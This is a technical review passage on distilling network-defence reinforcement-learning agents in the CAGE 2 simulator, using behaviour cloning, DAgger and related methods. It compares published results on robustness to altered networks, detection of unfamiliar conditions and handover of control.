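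Graph-based defenders include the network's connections in their input. In Ramamurthy and Dhir's design, every subnet, machine and decoy is a node with seven binary features: three for its type, two for recent activity and two for how far the attacker has compromised it. Links show which nodes may communicate. The policy twice combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, so the result reflects a machine's surroundings in the network instead of its place in a list. One output network picks a machine and another picks the command.

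Shuffling had no effect on these defenders. In the normal order, their best version scored −41.78 against b_line, much worse than the specialist, although it used a single policy for both attackers. Training also took 3 to 10 times as long as for other leading defenders.

Representing a network as a graph doesn't guarantee that a defender will transfer to other networks either. Nyberg and Johnson trained each of their graph-based defenders on a network of one size. In Ramamurthy and Dhir's tests, the one trained with 13 machines scored −32.67 at that size and between −70 and −92 at six other sizes. Ramamurthy and Dhir's own defender averaged −16.71 across all seven networks, but its training had included them.

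Graphs could still be useful for copying. Each of the 52 numbers refers to a known machine, so a program can rewrite every recorded observation as a graph and every recorded action as a machine and a command. A copy trained on the result would not be affected by shuffling, but its examples would still come from only one network.

### New addresses on the same network

Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, studied an even smaller change. They trained attackers, not defenders, on five versions of a network that differed only in their IP addresses, and tested them on a sixth. An agent that received each observation as text, including the addresses, won every game on the training versions and none on the new one. Another agent replaced each address with a description, such as an internal machine with port 22 open, and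 won about 66% of games on the new version.

Leaving out the addresses was not always enough. A Q-learning agent used hand-made features without addresses, but its win rate was still 28 percentage points lower on average when it played on a different version from the one it trained on.

Ondřej and colleagues also built a copy of a large language model that played the game, by training smaller models to predict its recorded actions. The copy still received the large model's written analysis of each situation. With the new addresses, the large model won 95% of games and the copy won 52%. The copy also won 52% with familiar addresses, so the gap came almost entirely from imitation rather than from the new addresses.

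The standard CAGE 2 observation contains no addresses, so changing the machines' addresses alone would not affect defenders that use it, as long as the machines stayed in the same order. A computer network can also be represented as a set of entities, one for each machine, instead of a graph. A Transformer can process these entities in any order. Ondřej and colleagues cite an agent of this kind that outperformed an ordinary neural network on unfamiliar computer networks in the YAWNING-TITAN simulator.

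### Small changes to the CAGE 2 network

In *Beyond CAGE* (2022), Wolk and colleagues also tested their defenders on three altered networks. In the first, they swapped the names and operating systems of four office machines, which also changed the routes an attacker could take from them. In the second, they did the same with two enterprise servers, without changing the routes. In the third, they only added routes from the office machines to the enterprise servers. The table also gives the mean returns against b_line and Meander over 100 steps.

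| Defender | Original network | Office machines swapped | Enterprise servers swapped | Routes added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 37 networks | −30.95 | −82.1 | −101.4 | −38.7 |
| Vote of 7 networks | −31.89 | −84.9 | −109.4 | −40.3 |
| PPO trained in stages | −38.06 | −73.4 | −76.9 | −48.1 |
| Staged PPO with learned action representation | −42.03 | −98.3 | −107.8 | −60.2 |
| Single PPO network | −39.86 | −50.7 | −93.4 | −39.8 |
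| Two-level PPO | −75.61 | −110.8 | −161.0 | −74.0 |

Every defender did worse after both swaps. The added routes harmed four of the six and made almost no difference to the other two.

The swaps change only the network's labels, so a defender that recognised machines by their role would have performed just as well. A defender that did nothing and one that followed the fixed Restore rule both scored within a few per cent of their original results on all three networks, which suggests that the attacks had not become much harder to stop. Wolk and colleagues attribute much of the loss after the server swap to decoys. Each decoy works only on certain operating systems, so the defenders were placing decoys that no longer suited the machines.

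Voting offered little protection. The group of 37 was the best defender on the original network, but after the office machines were swapped, the single PPO network beat it by more than 30 points. All 37 networks rely on the same fixed positions, so they probably made the same mistakes. Wolk and colleagues consider the added routes the most realistic change, because an organisation usually knows what runs on its machines but may not know every path between them.

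### The copies on two altered networks

In May 2025, Farooq and Kunz published tests of their copies on two altered networks. They did not retrain the copies. They moved two office machines from the user subnet to the enterprise subnet in one network, and moved the attacker's initial foothold to the enterprise subnet in the other. The table again sums the mean returns against both attackers.

| Defender | Original, 100 steps | Office machines moved, 100 | Foothold moved, 100 | Original, 50 steps | Office machines moved, 50 | Foothold moved, 50 |
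|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b_line specialist | −140.88 | −148.00 | −133.30 | −57.40 | −61.00 | −55.49 |
| red_meander specialist | −122.96 | −132.00 | −136.61 | −58.83 | −61.10 | −54.60 |
| Copy: neural network | −117.70 | −122.20 | −131.10 | −52.39 | −54.43 | −50.83 |
| Copy: support vector machine | −124.61 | −119.00 | −117.55 | −52.92 | −55.40 | −48.77 |
| Copy: VAE-V | −110.90 | −116.45 | −123.24 | −50.40 | −50.30 | −51.24 |
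| Selector, 5% errors | −117.60 | −120.08 | −131.74 | −50.40 | −50.38 | −57.98 |
| Selector, 10% errors | −123.10 | −126.14 | −136.64 | −52.30 | −52.69 | −59.45 |
| Selector, 15% errors | −126.60 | −128.32 | −138.01 | −54.00 | −54.90 | −60.40 |
| Selector, 20% errors | −127.43 | −130.50 | −139.93 | −55.40 | −56.40 | −61.70 |

These losses are far smaller than the effect of shuffling, so the network's machines probably kept their places in the observation. All three copies beat both specialists on both altered networks. Over 100 steps, the support vector machine scored 5.6 and 7.1 points higher on the altered networks than on the original. If returns varied as much as they did on the original network, those gains could easily be chance, but its leads of 13.0 and 15.8 points over the better specialist probably were not.

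The comparison with the specialists favours the copies, though, because half of each specialist's total comes from an attacker it never trained against. The selector with 5% errors is a fairer comparison because it nearly always uses the right specialist. With the office machines moved, the copies scored between 2.1 points below this selector and 3.6 above it over 100 steps, differences too small to distinguish from chance. With the foothold moved, the support vector machine beat the selector by 14.2 points, VAE-V by 8.5 and the neural network by 0.6. So the evidence that copies withstand change better than their teachers comes almost entirely from the network with the moved foothold.

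One plausible reason for such an advantage is that the copies trained on records from both attackers, which covered more situations than either specialist had met. The support vector machine also had linear boundaries. Each of the 52 numbers changes an action's score by a fixed amount, so a strange pattern on one machine can shift the scores only by a limited amount. A specialist's neural network can respond to combinations of inputs, including some that mattered only on the old computer network. VAE-V's penalty on detail may have had a similar effect to the linear boundaries. But the neural-network copy, with only ten units, was simple too and held up worst, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation. Farooq and Kunz suggest that support vector machines may depend less on the computer network's layout. Repeating the test with several copies of each kind would show whether that is true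 or whether this support vector machine did well by chance.

Results from the network with the moved foothold are weak evidence on this question, because the attacks changed as well. b_line still relied on its map of the original network, which was now wrong. Both attackers also started nearer to the operational server. The wrong map should weaken b_line and the shorter route should strengthen it, but the returns measure only the combined effect. Most defenders did better against b_line than they had on the original network, while all of them did worse against red_meander.

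The selectors' results on this network are also odd. A selector that used the wrong specialist in half of all episodes should score about −135 over 100 steps, the average of the two specialists' sums. The selector with a 20% error rate should have done better than that, yet it scored −139.93. Chance may explain this, but the result makes the copies' lead over the selectors less convincing.

Testing a defender that does nothing would have shown how much the attacks themselves had changed. In an extreme example, Ramamurthy and Dhir's defender scored −2.40 against Meander on a network of 1,000 machines, largely, they say, because the attacker had difficulty on such a large network. In Farooq and Kunz's test, it would also help to correct b_line's map and train new specialists on the altered network. The specialists' returns would show what a defender could still achieve there.

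### From a simulator to a working network

A real network differs from a simulator in many ways. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) lists authentication delays, actions that only partly succeed, services that depend on one another and the habits of legitimate users. It also cites an early CybORG experiment in which policies trained in simulation succeeded only 66% of the time on a matching emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines.

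Legitimate users also set off alerts. In Du and Kiekintveld's test network, an administrator's routine health check looks the same as an attacker's scan, and a backup job can overlap the attacker's session in the logs. If nearly every scan in its training data came from an attacker, a policy trained by imitation could disconnect the administrator.

Timing differs too. Isolating a machine took less than a second in this network, while rebooting one took 2 to 6 seconds, and the defender learned to prefer isolation when either would work. In a simulator without such delays, training does not reward that preference, so a student can't learn it from the teacher's records. A teacher may also have adapted to faults in its simulator, and even repairing them would then change the conditions it learned under.

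Du and Kiekintveld trained their defender in an emulated network with eight machines, scripted users and real software, instead of in a simulator. The defender learns a model of how the network responds and trains mostly inside that model. It acts every five seconds, so even with eight replicas running for three days it could complete at most about 415,000 steps, a sixth of the number Bates and colleagues used in simulation.

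Du and Kiekintveld's defender scored −48 against a cautious attacker that withdraws at any sign of deception, and −38 against a bolder one. The better of two standard reinforcement-learning methods scored −102 and −76 with the same training time, and a hand-written set of rules scored −138 and −88. When user activity suddenly increased during an episode, the defender's model had trouble separating the effects of that activity from those of the defender's own actions. All the learned defenders trained in the emulated network, so the experiment doesn't measure how much worse a simulator-trained defender would do there. Du and Kiekintveld did not test their defender against unfamiliar attackers or on a production network.

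A teacher trained this way could be a good source of recordings. With eight replicas, recording 100 episodes would take less than two hours, plus the time to reset the machines. The pairs would reflect real delays and a realistic mix of alerts. The copy's performance would still depend on how similar the emulated network was to the one it had to defend.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A defender that recognised unfamiliar conditions could call for help or hand over control. The simplest way to detect changes to the network is to compare the current list of machines, operating systems and subnets with the list from the teacher's simulator, which a program can do without machine learning. This check would have caught both of Wolk and colleagues' swaps and both of Farooq and Kunz's moves. But it needs an accurate inventory, and Wolk and colleagues point out that even sophisticated organisations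 find one hard to maintain.

An out-of-distribution detector could reveal a new attacker, which an inventory can't, by scoring how unusual each observation, or each change between observations, is compared with the records. The threshold would have to be strict, since false alarms on 0.1% of steps would interrupt about one in ten 100-step episodes. The attack would also have to leave unusual traces. Activity on an operational host that b_line never touches would stand out against the records of a b_line specialist, but a stealthy exploit usually leaves the machine looking quiet.

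Recognising a known attacker is easier than recognising a new one. Du and Kiekintveld's defender includes a network that learns to predict the attacker's next action and target from recent observations. The network's internal representation clearly separated two attackers, both of which had been present in training. A third attacker might look unfamiliar, or it might resemble one of those two closely enough to be mistaken for it.

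Ramamurthy and Dhir train their defender to map each network into a region of its internal representation that training has covered, so that the policy can apply what it has learned. This could make unfamiliar networks harder to detect, because their representations might resemble those of familiar ones.

### Handing over control

A fixed rule is the simplest fallback, but it helps only if the learned defender has become worse than the rule. The Restore rule that Wolk and colleagues tested had a summed return of about −377 over 100 steps and scored nearly the same on the altered networks. The worst learned defender there scored −161, so switching to the rule would have lost points in every case. After Ramamurthy and Dhir's shuffle, the two PPO specialists lost about 1,220 points between them, and the Restore rule would have done far better, provided it looked up machines by name. A detector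 therefore has to estimate how badly the defender is doing as well as whether something has changed.

When the network or the attacker's behaviour changes, another trained policy can take over, but only if it already suits the new conditions. When Ramamurthy and Dhir changed the network halfway through an episode, a PPO defender's average reward fell from −0.47 per step just before the change to about −2.8 afterwards. When a second PPO defender, trained on the new network, took over at the right moment, the average was −1.03 at step 75 and −0.59 at step 100. A graph-based defender managed about −1.2 to −1.3 without any switch, but it had also trained on the new network. Potteiger and colleagues cite earlier work that switches defence policies when the attacker's behaviour changes.

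A person can deal with situations nobody prepared for, but needs time to decide. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, an operator who took five minutes would miss 60 of the defender's turns. Something would have to contain the attack in the meantime, perhaps by isolating the affected machine, which would also cut off its users. Neither Wolk and colleagues nor Du and Kiekintveld tested a handover to a person.

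### Preparing the copy for a different mix of states

Distributionally robust cloning prepares the copy during training for states that may be more common in use than in the records. DrilDICE, a method from Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{d}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\bigl[\ell(\pi(s),\pi_T(s))\bigr]-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d_D)$$

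Here $\ell$ is the copy's loss in state $s$, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $d_D$ is the distribution of the recorded data. The inner maximisation searches for a distribution $d$ on which the copy does badly, and the last term penalises distributions far from the data. Seo and colleagues allow only distributions that some policy could produce in the environment. Without this restriction and the penalty, the search would put all the weight on the worst state. In practice, the method weights each recorded pair and tends to give more weight to pairs that the copy gets wrong.

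The calculation requires the starting states and the state that followed each action, so shuffled pairs can be used only if they keep their episode and step numbers. The method also assumes a deterministic teacher and full knowledge of the state.

In a small grid world with four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the teacher scores 100, ordinary cloning scored 88.5 and DrilDICE 95.0. In the worst quarter of episodes, ordinary cloning scored 55.3 and DrilDICE 80.2. They also skewed the data for three simulated robot tasks towards certain states or actions, and DrilDICE had the best average score in 17 of 18 settings. In one Walker2d setting, DrilDICE scored 73.7 and ordinary cloning 22.9.

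In all these tests, the teacher's actions were still correct and the environment responded as before. Seo and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in how the environment responds. For a network defender, the attacker is part of the environment, so DrilDICE does not solve the problem of a new attacker or a moved machine. It might help a copy of a single specialist whose recordings contain too many quiet periods and too few emergencies, as long as there are some emergencies to reweight.

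## Having the teacher label the states the copy reaches

When the teacher is a trained policy, a program can run the copy, pass the teacher each observation the copy receives, and record the action the teacher would have taken. The labels then cover the states that the copy's own errors lead to. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) introduced the standard method for this, DAgger (dataset aggregation). A human expert labels slowly, gets tired, and may find it hard to judge a situation that someone else's mistakes created. A trained policy doesn't have these problems, and at the 0.27 milliseconds per decision that Wolk and colleagues measured for one PPO network, 100,000 labels take 27 seconds.

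### The DAgger loop

1. Record the teacher and fit a first copy by behaviour cloning.
2. Run the copy in the simulator. At every step, save the action the teacher would have taken, but carry out the copy's action.
3. Add the new pairs to all the earlier ones and fit a new copy to the whole set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for several rounds, then keep the copy that does best in fresh episodes.

For a defender with one specialist per attacker, the program could look like this:

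```
data = recordings of each specialist against its own attacker
defender = fit(data)
for round in range(N):
    for episode in range(E):
        attacker = pick_attacker()
        teacher = specialists[attacker]
        env = make_env(attacker, max_steps=T)
        obs = env.reset(seed=new_seed())
        teacher.clear_memory()
        done = False
        while not done:
            p = teacher.probabilities(obs)     # the label
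            action = defender.choose(obs)      # what happens
            data.add(attacker, round, episode, obs, p)
            obs, reward, ended, cut_off = env.step(action)
            teacher.note_action(action)
            done = ended or cut_off
    defender = fit(data)
    save(defender, mean_return(defender))
keep the saved defender with the best mean return
```

If the copy leaves the operational server under the attacker's control for 30 steps, its episode adds 30 rows from an emergency that takes up only one row in a good teacher's own recordings. If the teacher would have used Restore at every step, all 30 rows get that label. Longer errors therefore add more labels. Keeping the old pairs in the training data stops the next copy from losing its ordinary skills while it learns to handle emergencies.

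In round $i$ of the full method, the program carries out the teacher's action rather than the copy's with probability $\beta_i$, which shrinks towards zero. Without the teacher's actions, the first copies may spend most of their episodes in states that later copies will never reach. *Dr. Grasp-RL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp objects, instead has the teacher control half of the simulated worlds and the current copy control the other half. In the copy's half, the teacher labels failed approaches and recoveries but never takes over.

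### What the guarantee covers

Ross and colleagues treat each round as one turn of a repeated prediction problem. The current copy reaches certain states, and its loss is how often it disagrees with the teacher there. Refitting on all the data picks the policy that would have done best over every round so far. With suitable loss functions, the average loss of the successive copies approaches $\varepsilon_N$, the average loss of the best single policy chosen with hindsight. At least one copy must do as well as the average, and its loss comes from states that it reached itself. Its return therefore satisfies

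$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{copy}) \le \mu\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}$$

where $\mu$ is the recoverability parameter. For a good CAGE 2 teacher, $\mu$ might be about 11 points. With 100 steps and an $\varepsilon_N$ of 1%, the first term is 11 points. The worst-case bound for ordinary cloning at the same error rate is about 1,000 points, which is the whole range of the return and so no assurance at all.

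But more rounds won't bring down a high $\varepsilon_N$ if the classifier is too small to match the teacher or the labels conflict. The proof also needs a strongly convex loss, a condition that neural networks and random forests don't meet.

The comparison looks different when the cost is the number of episodes. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra give DAgger's regret after $n$ labelled episodes as being of order

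$$\frac{\mu\,T\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

while cloning with log loss has regret of order $R\log|\Pi|/n$. DAgger has the better bound only if $\mu T$ is smaller than $R$. On the CAGE 2 network, $\mu T$ is about 1,100 and $R$ about 1,000, so there is nothing to choose between them. Foster and colleagues also prove that for deterministic policies shared across steps, interaction can't reduce the number of episodes in general, even in easy environments. The case for DAgger therefore depends on the conditions that cloning's guarantee needs and that merged defenders often lack, such as a classifier able to represent the teacher.

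### Results with human and software teachers

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human teacher. Training a cloned controller on more laps of the teacher's driving did not improve it, because the laps were nearly all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. The controller trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

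In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned controller had no examples of what to do when it was right up against one, and it often got stuck there. DAgger added those examples. Its controller covered an average distance of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long, and 3,030 when the planner acted part of the time in early rounds. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner helped by freeing Mario when he was stuck, which left fewer near-identical rows in the data. A defender that repeats one useless action could also fill its dataset with near-identical rows.

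Those comparisons don't show whether DAgger helps because it labels the states the copy reaches or only because it adds more labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in a task that resembles network defence in some ways. A PPO teacher chooses from 16 actions to push clutter away from a target object, and the copy sees less than the teacher because the robot's arm blocks the camera. With 26,373 labels each, a copy trained only on the teacher's states succeeded in 66.7% of cases, and one trained with labels on its own states succeeded in 87.8%. At least in this task, the choice of which states to label made a large difference.

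### Counting labels instead of episodes

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, argue that the number of episodes is the wrong cost to count when each label takes an expert's time. Their method, STAGGER, runs the current copy for an episode, picks one state from it at random, gets the teacher's label for that state alone and updates the copy before the next episode. For a deterministic teacher that the classifier can represent, they prove that after $N$ labels the regret is at most

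$$\mu\,T\,\frac{\log|\Pi| + 2\log(1/\delta)}{N}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. If an interactive label costs as much as $C$ recorded pairs, cloning on the same budget has regret of order $RT\log|\Pi|/(CN)$. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$. The improvement comes from using each label at once. A method that waits for a whole labelled episode before it updates can need $T$ times as many labels.

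The experiments used four simulated robots with 1,000-step episodes. On several of them, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was largest on the harder tasks and small for the Ant and Hopper robots. For the Walker robot, asking the teacher for labels looked worthwhile even if each label took three times as much effort to collect as a recorded pair. These robots have continuous actions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

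Li and Zhang also combined recordings with interactive labels. In their example, the teacher operates at the edge of a cliff. A copy trained only on labels keeps falling off before it can learn much. Training only on recordings keeps the copy on the edge, but it gets stuck in a rest area that the teacher never enters. Training on recordings and then on a few labels solves both problems, which is a good reason to start DAgger with a cloned defender.

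A PPO teacher, however, needs very little computation to label a state, while a network simulator takes time to run, which Li and Zhang do not count. With one label per 100-step episode, 10,000 labels could require a million simulator steps, so it makes more sense to label every step. Li and Zhang's method would suit a slow teacher, such as Hammar and colleagues' planner, which searches for 15 seconds per move and would take about 42 hours to produce 10,000 labels.

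### Labels from states the teacher rarely visited

Both guarantees measure success against the teacher, and a teacher can give poor labels. PPO trains on episodes that its own policy produces. Early in training, the policy is weak and constantly loses servers, so it gets plenty of practice with emergencies. Later updates come from calmer episodes, and the network may forget how to handle emergencies.

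Witty, Lee and colleagues tested this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) with agents trained on the Atari game Amidar, in which the player moves along the lines of a grid to fill them in. They started the agents in positions from human games, from other agents' games, or after 10 to 20 random moves. They also altered the board in ways that play could never produce. In one case, filling in a single line segment in advance reduced the agent's score to about a tenth. The agents consistently overestimated how well they would do in all the unfamiliar positions. Training with 50 random moves at the start of each episode helped most and nearly doubled the score from human starting positions.

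*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) tests this more directly. They trained ten PPO agents on each of four simulated robots and had each agent take over in the middle of another's successful run. The original agents could nearly always continue from these states, so success was still possible from them.

| Robot | Failures by the original PPO agents | Failures by PPO agents that took over |
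|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Each humanoid agent had learned to balance in its own posture and often fell when it started in another agent's. Ant has four legs and seldom falls. A computer network may be closer to Ant, because Restore can undo most damage. A copy's first errors also start from the teacher's own states, so the states they lead to are probably more familiar to the teacher than another agent's would be. But Lan and colleagues used only states from successful runs, while a copy that is performing badly needs labels for states from failed runs.

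There is also evidence that reinforcement learning teaches a policy to recover from mistakes better than demonstrations do. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025), a robot policy trained by reinforcement learning recovered from failed grasps, while one trained on demonstrations carried on as if it were holding the object. An imperfect teacher may therefore still choose a better action in a bad state than the copy would.

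In network defence, the teacher can also mislabel an unfamiliar state that produces a familiar observation. If the copy uses Remove too late, a teacher that sees only the 52 numbers gets the same observation as after a successful Remove, so it acts as if the machine were clean. DAgger would then add many rows with the wrong action. A teacher trained on the simulator's true state would give the right action. Boyalakuntla and colleagues' teacher could do this because it knew where every object was. But the copy would then have to imitate a teacher with information it lacks, which widens the imitation gap.

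A researcher can check the teacher's labels before relying on them by saving simulator states from the copy's episodes, then having the teacher finish some of the episodes and the copy finish others. The fixed rule that only uses Restore is a useful third defender for comparison. If the teacher does no better than the other two from a certain kind of state, its labels there aren't worth learning.

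More training can then improve the teacher. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier, choosing those where its estimated return was now low. When they applied this to another algorithm, soft actor-critic, its humanoid agents failed 5.8% of the time after taking over from one another, down from 38.0%, with the same number of training steps.

Developers of language models face the same choice when they train a small student on a stronger model. They can use the teacher's recorded outputs or on-policy distillation, in which the student writes and the teacher gives its probabilities for each next token. On-policy distillation is close to DAgger, and recent tests have found the same weakness in it. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), the teacher solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems alone and the student 73.8%, but the teacher's accuracy fell as it continued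 from longer stretches of the student's work. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the decline was marked when the student's answer was wrong, and therefore trains on only the first part of wrong answers. For tasks with several turns, *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) found that starting from the teacher's own text worked better than starting from the student's when the gap between the models was large, and just as well when the teacher was already reliable. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to complete the student's unfinished answers correctly. That would probably suit network defence better than cutting episodes short, because the later steps contain the recoveries that the copy needs to learn.

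### Teachers with memory and teams of specialists

A teacher with memory has to follow the copy's episode from the start. Fan and Obst (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy*, did this with a simulated air-hockey defender that loses sight of the puck for up to half a second. While labelling a copy's episode, they passed the teacher every observation the copy had received and every command the copy had given. Erasing the teacher's memory at the moment the puck disappeared sharply reduced the teacher's save rate, but erasing it while the puck was visible had no effect.

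The teacher must receive the action the copy took, not the one the teacher recommended. For example, Le and Stadler's defender tracks possible network states by simulating its last action in each of them. Suppose this defender is the teacher, and it recommends Restore but the copy places a decoy. If the program reports a Restore, the teacher will treat the server as clean and neglect it in its next labels, although the attacker still controls it.

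With several specialists, the program also has to choose which one labels each state. In a simulator this is easy, because the program picked the attacker. The copy's input still doesn't identify the attacker, so DAgger cannot close the imitation gap. Where the specialists' actions differ, the copy again learns a weighted average of them.

The weights do improve, because they now reflect what each attacker does when the copy is defending. Labelling the copy's own episodes also helps if the copy receives its previous action as input and mistakes its own random choice of a decoy for evidence of b_line. In those episodes, the copy places the decoy equally often against both attackers, and the right specialist labels the states in each case. The first recordings still contain the false association, but after nine more rounds of the same size they make up only a tenth of the data.

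On a real network, the attacker's identity may be unknown. If the attack is new, no matching specialist exists to supply a label, and a label from the wrong specialist could make the copy worse.

### Disturbing the teacher during recording

DART, a 2017 method by Laskey and colleagues, gets examples of recovery without letting the copy act. It adds random disturbances to the teacher's actions during recording but saves the actions the teacher intended. The recording therefore captures how the teacher responds to the effects of the disturbances. DART adjusts the size of the disturbances to match the copy's typical errors.

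For a network defender, the program could replace the teacher's action in 1% of steps, which is enough to disturb most 100-step episodes at least once. Choosing the replacement uniformly at random from all 145 actions would be wasteful, since 104 of them place decoys. It would be better to substitute the errors the first copy makes, such as placing a decoy where the teacher would use Remove. A single replaced action also leads to fewer bad states than a copy that makes the same error ten times in a row, so DART would produce fewer examples of long emergencies than DAgger.

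Recordings can also begin in a compromised network. For example, a defender that does nothing could run for 20 steps before the teacher takes over. The teacher's inputs must include the detections from those steps, or the network will appear quiet. This produces many emergencies, but they may not be the ones the copy causes. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trained robots to recover from randomly chosen bad positions, notes that its tests covered states the designer had sampled, not those the learning policy would reach. Its recovery policy probably faced harder states in use. A sensible compromise is to start from states saved in the copy's own episodes.

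### Giving costly mistakes more weight

Like behaviour cloning, DAgger counts every disagreement equally. VIPER, a 2018 method for turning a trained policy into a decision tree, runs the DAgger loop but samples training rows in proportion to

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the teacher's expected return and the return after the worst possible action. If the worst action in a quiet network is a needless Restore, the weight is about 1. If the attacker is disrupting the operational server, it is about 11. In the earlier example of a tree leaf with 90 quiet rows and 10 emergencies, the emergencies would have a total weight of 110 against 90, so the leaf's label would change from "decoy" to "Restore". The weight depends on the worst action, though, and the copy may never be tempted to choose it.

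AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell published in 2014, measures the value of individual actions. The copy acts until a randomly chosen step, the program tries one action there, and the teacher finishes the episode. The return from that step onward becomes the training target for that action. The copy learns which actions led to good returns, so it doesn't have to imitate the teacher's poor choices. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also has the copy start an episode and the teacher finish it, as one way to collect data for language-model agents.

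This takes far more computation than plain labels. At about half a second per state, comparing the teacher's action with the copy's in 10,000 states would take about 1.5 hours plus the simulator's running time. Testing all 145 actions would take more than four days. The results also depend on the assumption that the teacher will handle the rest of the episode. Delaying a Restore may appear to do little harm because the teacher would repair the damage at the next step, although the copy would not.

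### Continuing with reinforcement learning

A researcher can also use cloning to get a reasonable defender quickly and then improve it with rewards. The copy could then learn from its own mistakes and surpass its teacher. *The Blindfolded Controller* (2026) describes such a method, in which a network first imitates the choices of a model that is given only a written description of the task, and PPO then improves the network.

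The handover to PPO can go wrong because cloning doesn't train the critic, a second network that PPO needs to predict returns. PPO rates an action by comparing its return with the critic's prediction, so poor predictions could push a good policy in the wrong direction. *GuideWalk* (2026) trains the critic during DAgger, on the returns from the student's own episodes, so that it is ready when reinforcement learning begins.

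*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models into Lightweight Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation alone with imitation followed by PPO on a modified CAGE 2 network. The teacher was a cybersecurity-trained language model with 8 billion parameters, and the copy had 64,910. The modified scenario has positive rewards, so the scores aren't comparable with other CAGE 2 results.

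During distillation, Tholl and colleagues used a mask that set the probability of every action except the teacher's choice to zero. The teacher therefore chose every action for 240 episodes, while the copy trained on those choices with the usual log loss. The copy saw only states that the teacher's actions produced, as in behaviour cloning, although the paper calls the method online distillation. (One remark in the results could mean that only the tests on other networks used this mask.) Their PPO baseline averaged 32 steps per episode, so the copy probably had about 7,700 labels.

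The copy still beat the baseline. Some PPO runs overtook it within 50,000 training episodes. The average of ten runs also overtook it at times after about 23,000 episodes, but never for long. Tholl and colleagues repeated the process on nine networks with 4 to 12 machines, training a new copy for each. PPO overtook the copy after about 700 episodes on the network with seven machines, and had roughly caught up by episode 1,250 on four others. The copy's main advantages were therefore an early lead and more consistent results between runs.

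Moving on to rewards made the copy worse. As the teacher's influence declined, performance fell until it matched the PPO baseline. Tholl and colleagues tried seven remedies, and none consistently beat the teacher:

- Three gave the critic more or different training, and performance still fell to the baseline by about episode 2,000.
- Stopping the critic's training caused a sharp drop.
- Lower learning rates and a slower reduction in the teacher's influence only delayed the decline.
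- Soft labels gave a worse start and a better finish, but the copy still didn't reach the teacher's level.

Tholl and colleagues suggest that the rewards favour a different kind of policy from the teacher's. That is possible, but the teacher scored higher on those same rewards, so they alone don't explain why PPO moved away from the teacher's policy. The problem may be the optimisation. The remedies ran for 2,000 episodes, and the baseline needed more than ten times as many to reach the copy's level. One remedy started with a trained critic, but that critic had learned to predict the PPO baseline's returns, not the copy's. Training the critic on the copy's own episodes, as *GuideWalk* does, would be a better test.

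The experiment also does not test DAgger for network defence. Unlike a PPO teacher, a language model did not learn its policy by acting in the simulator, so its advice may depend less on whether it has visited a particular state. Removing the mask would be a small change to the program. The copy would then act while the language model labelled the states it reached, which would show whether those labels improve the copy further.
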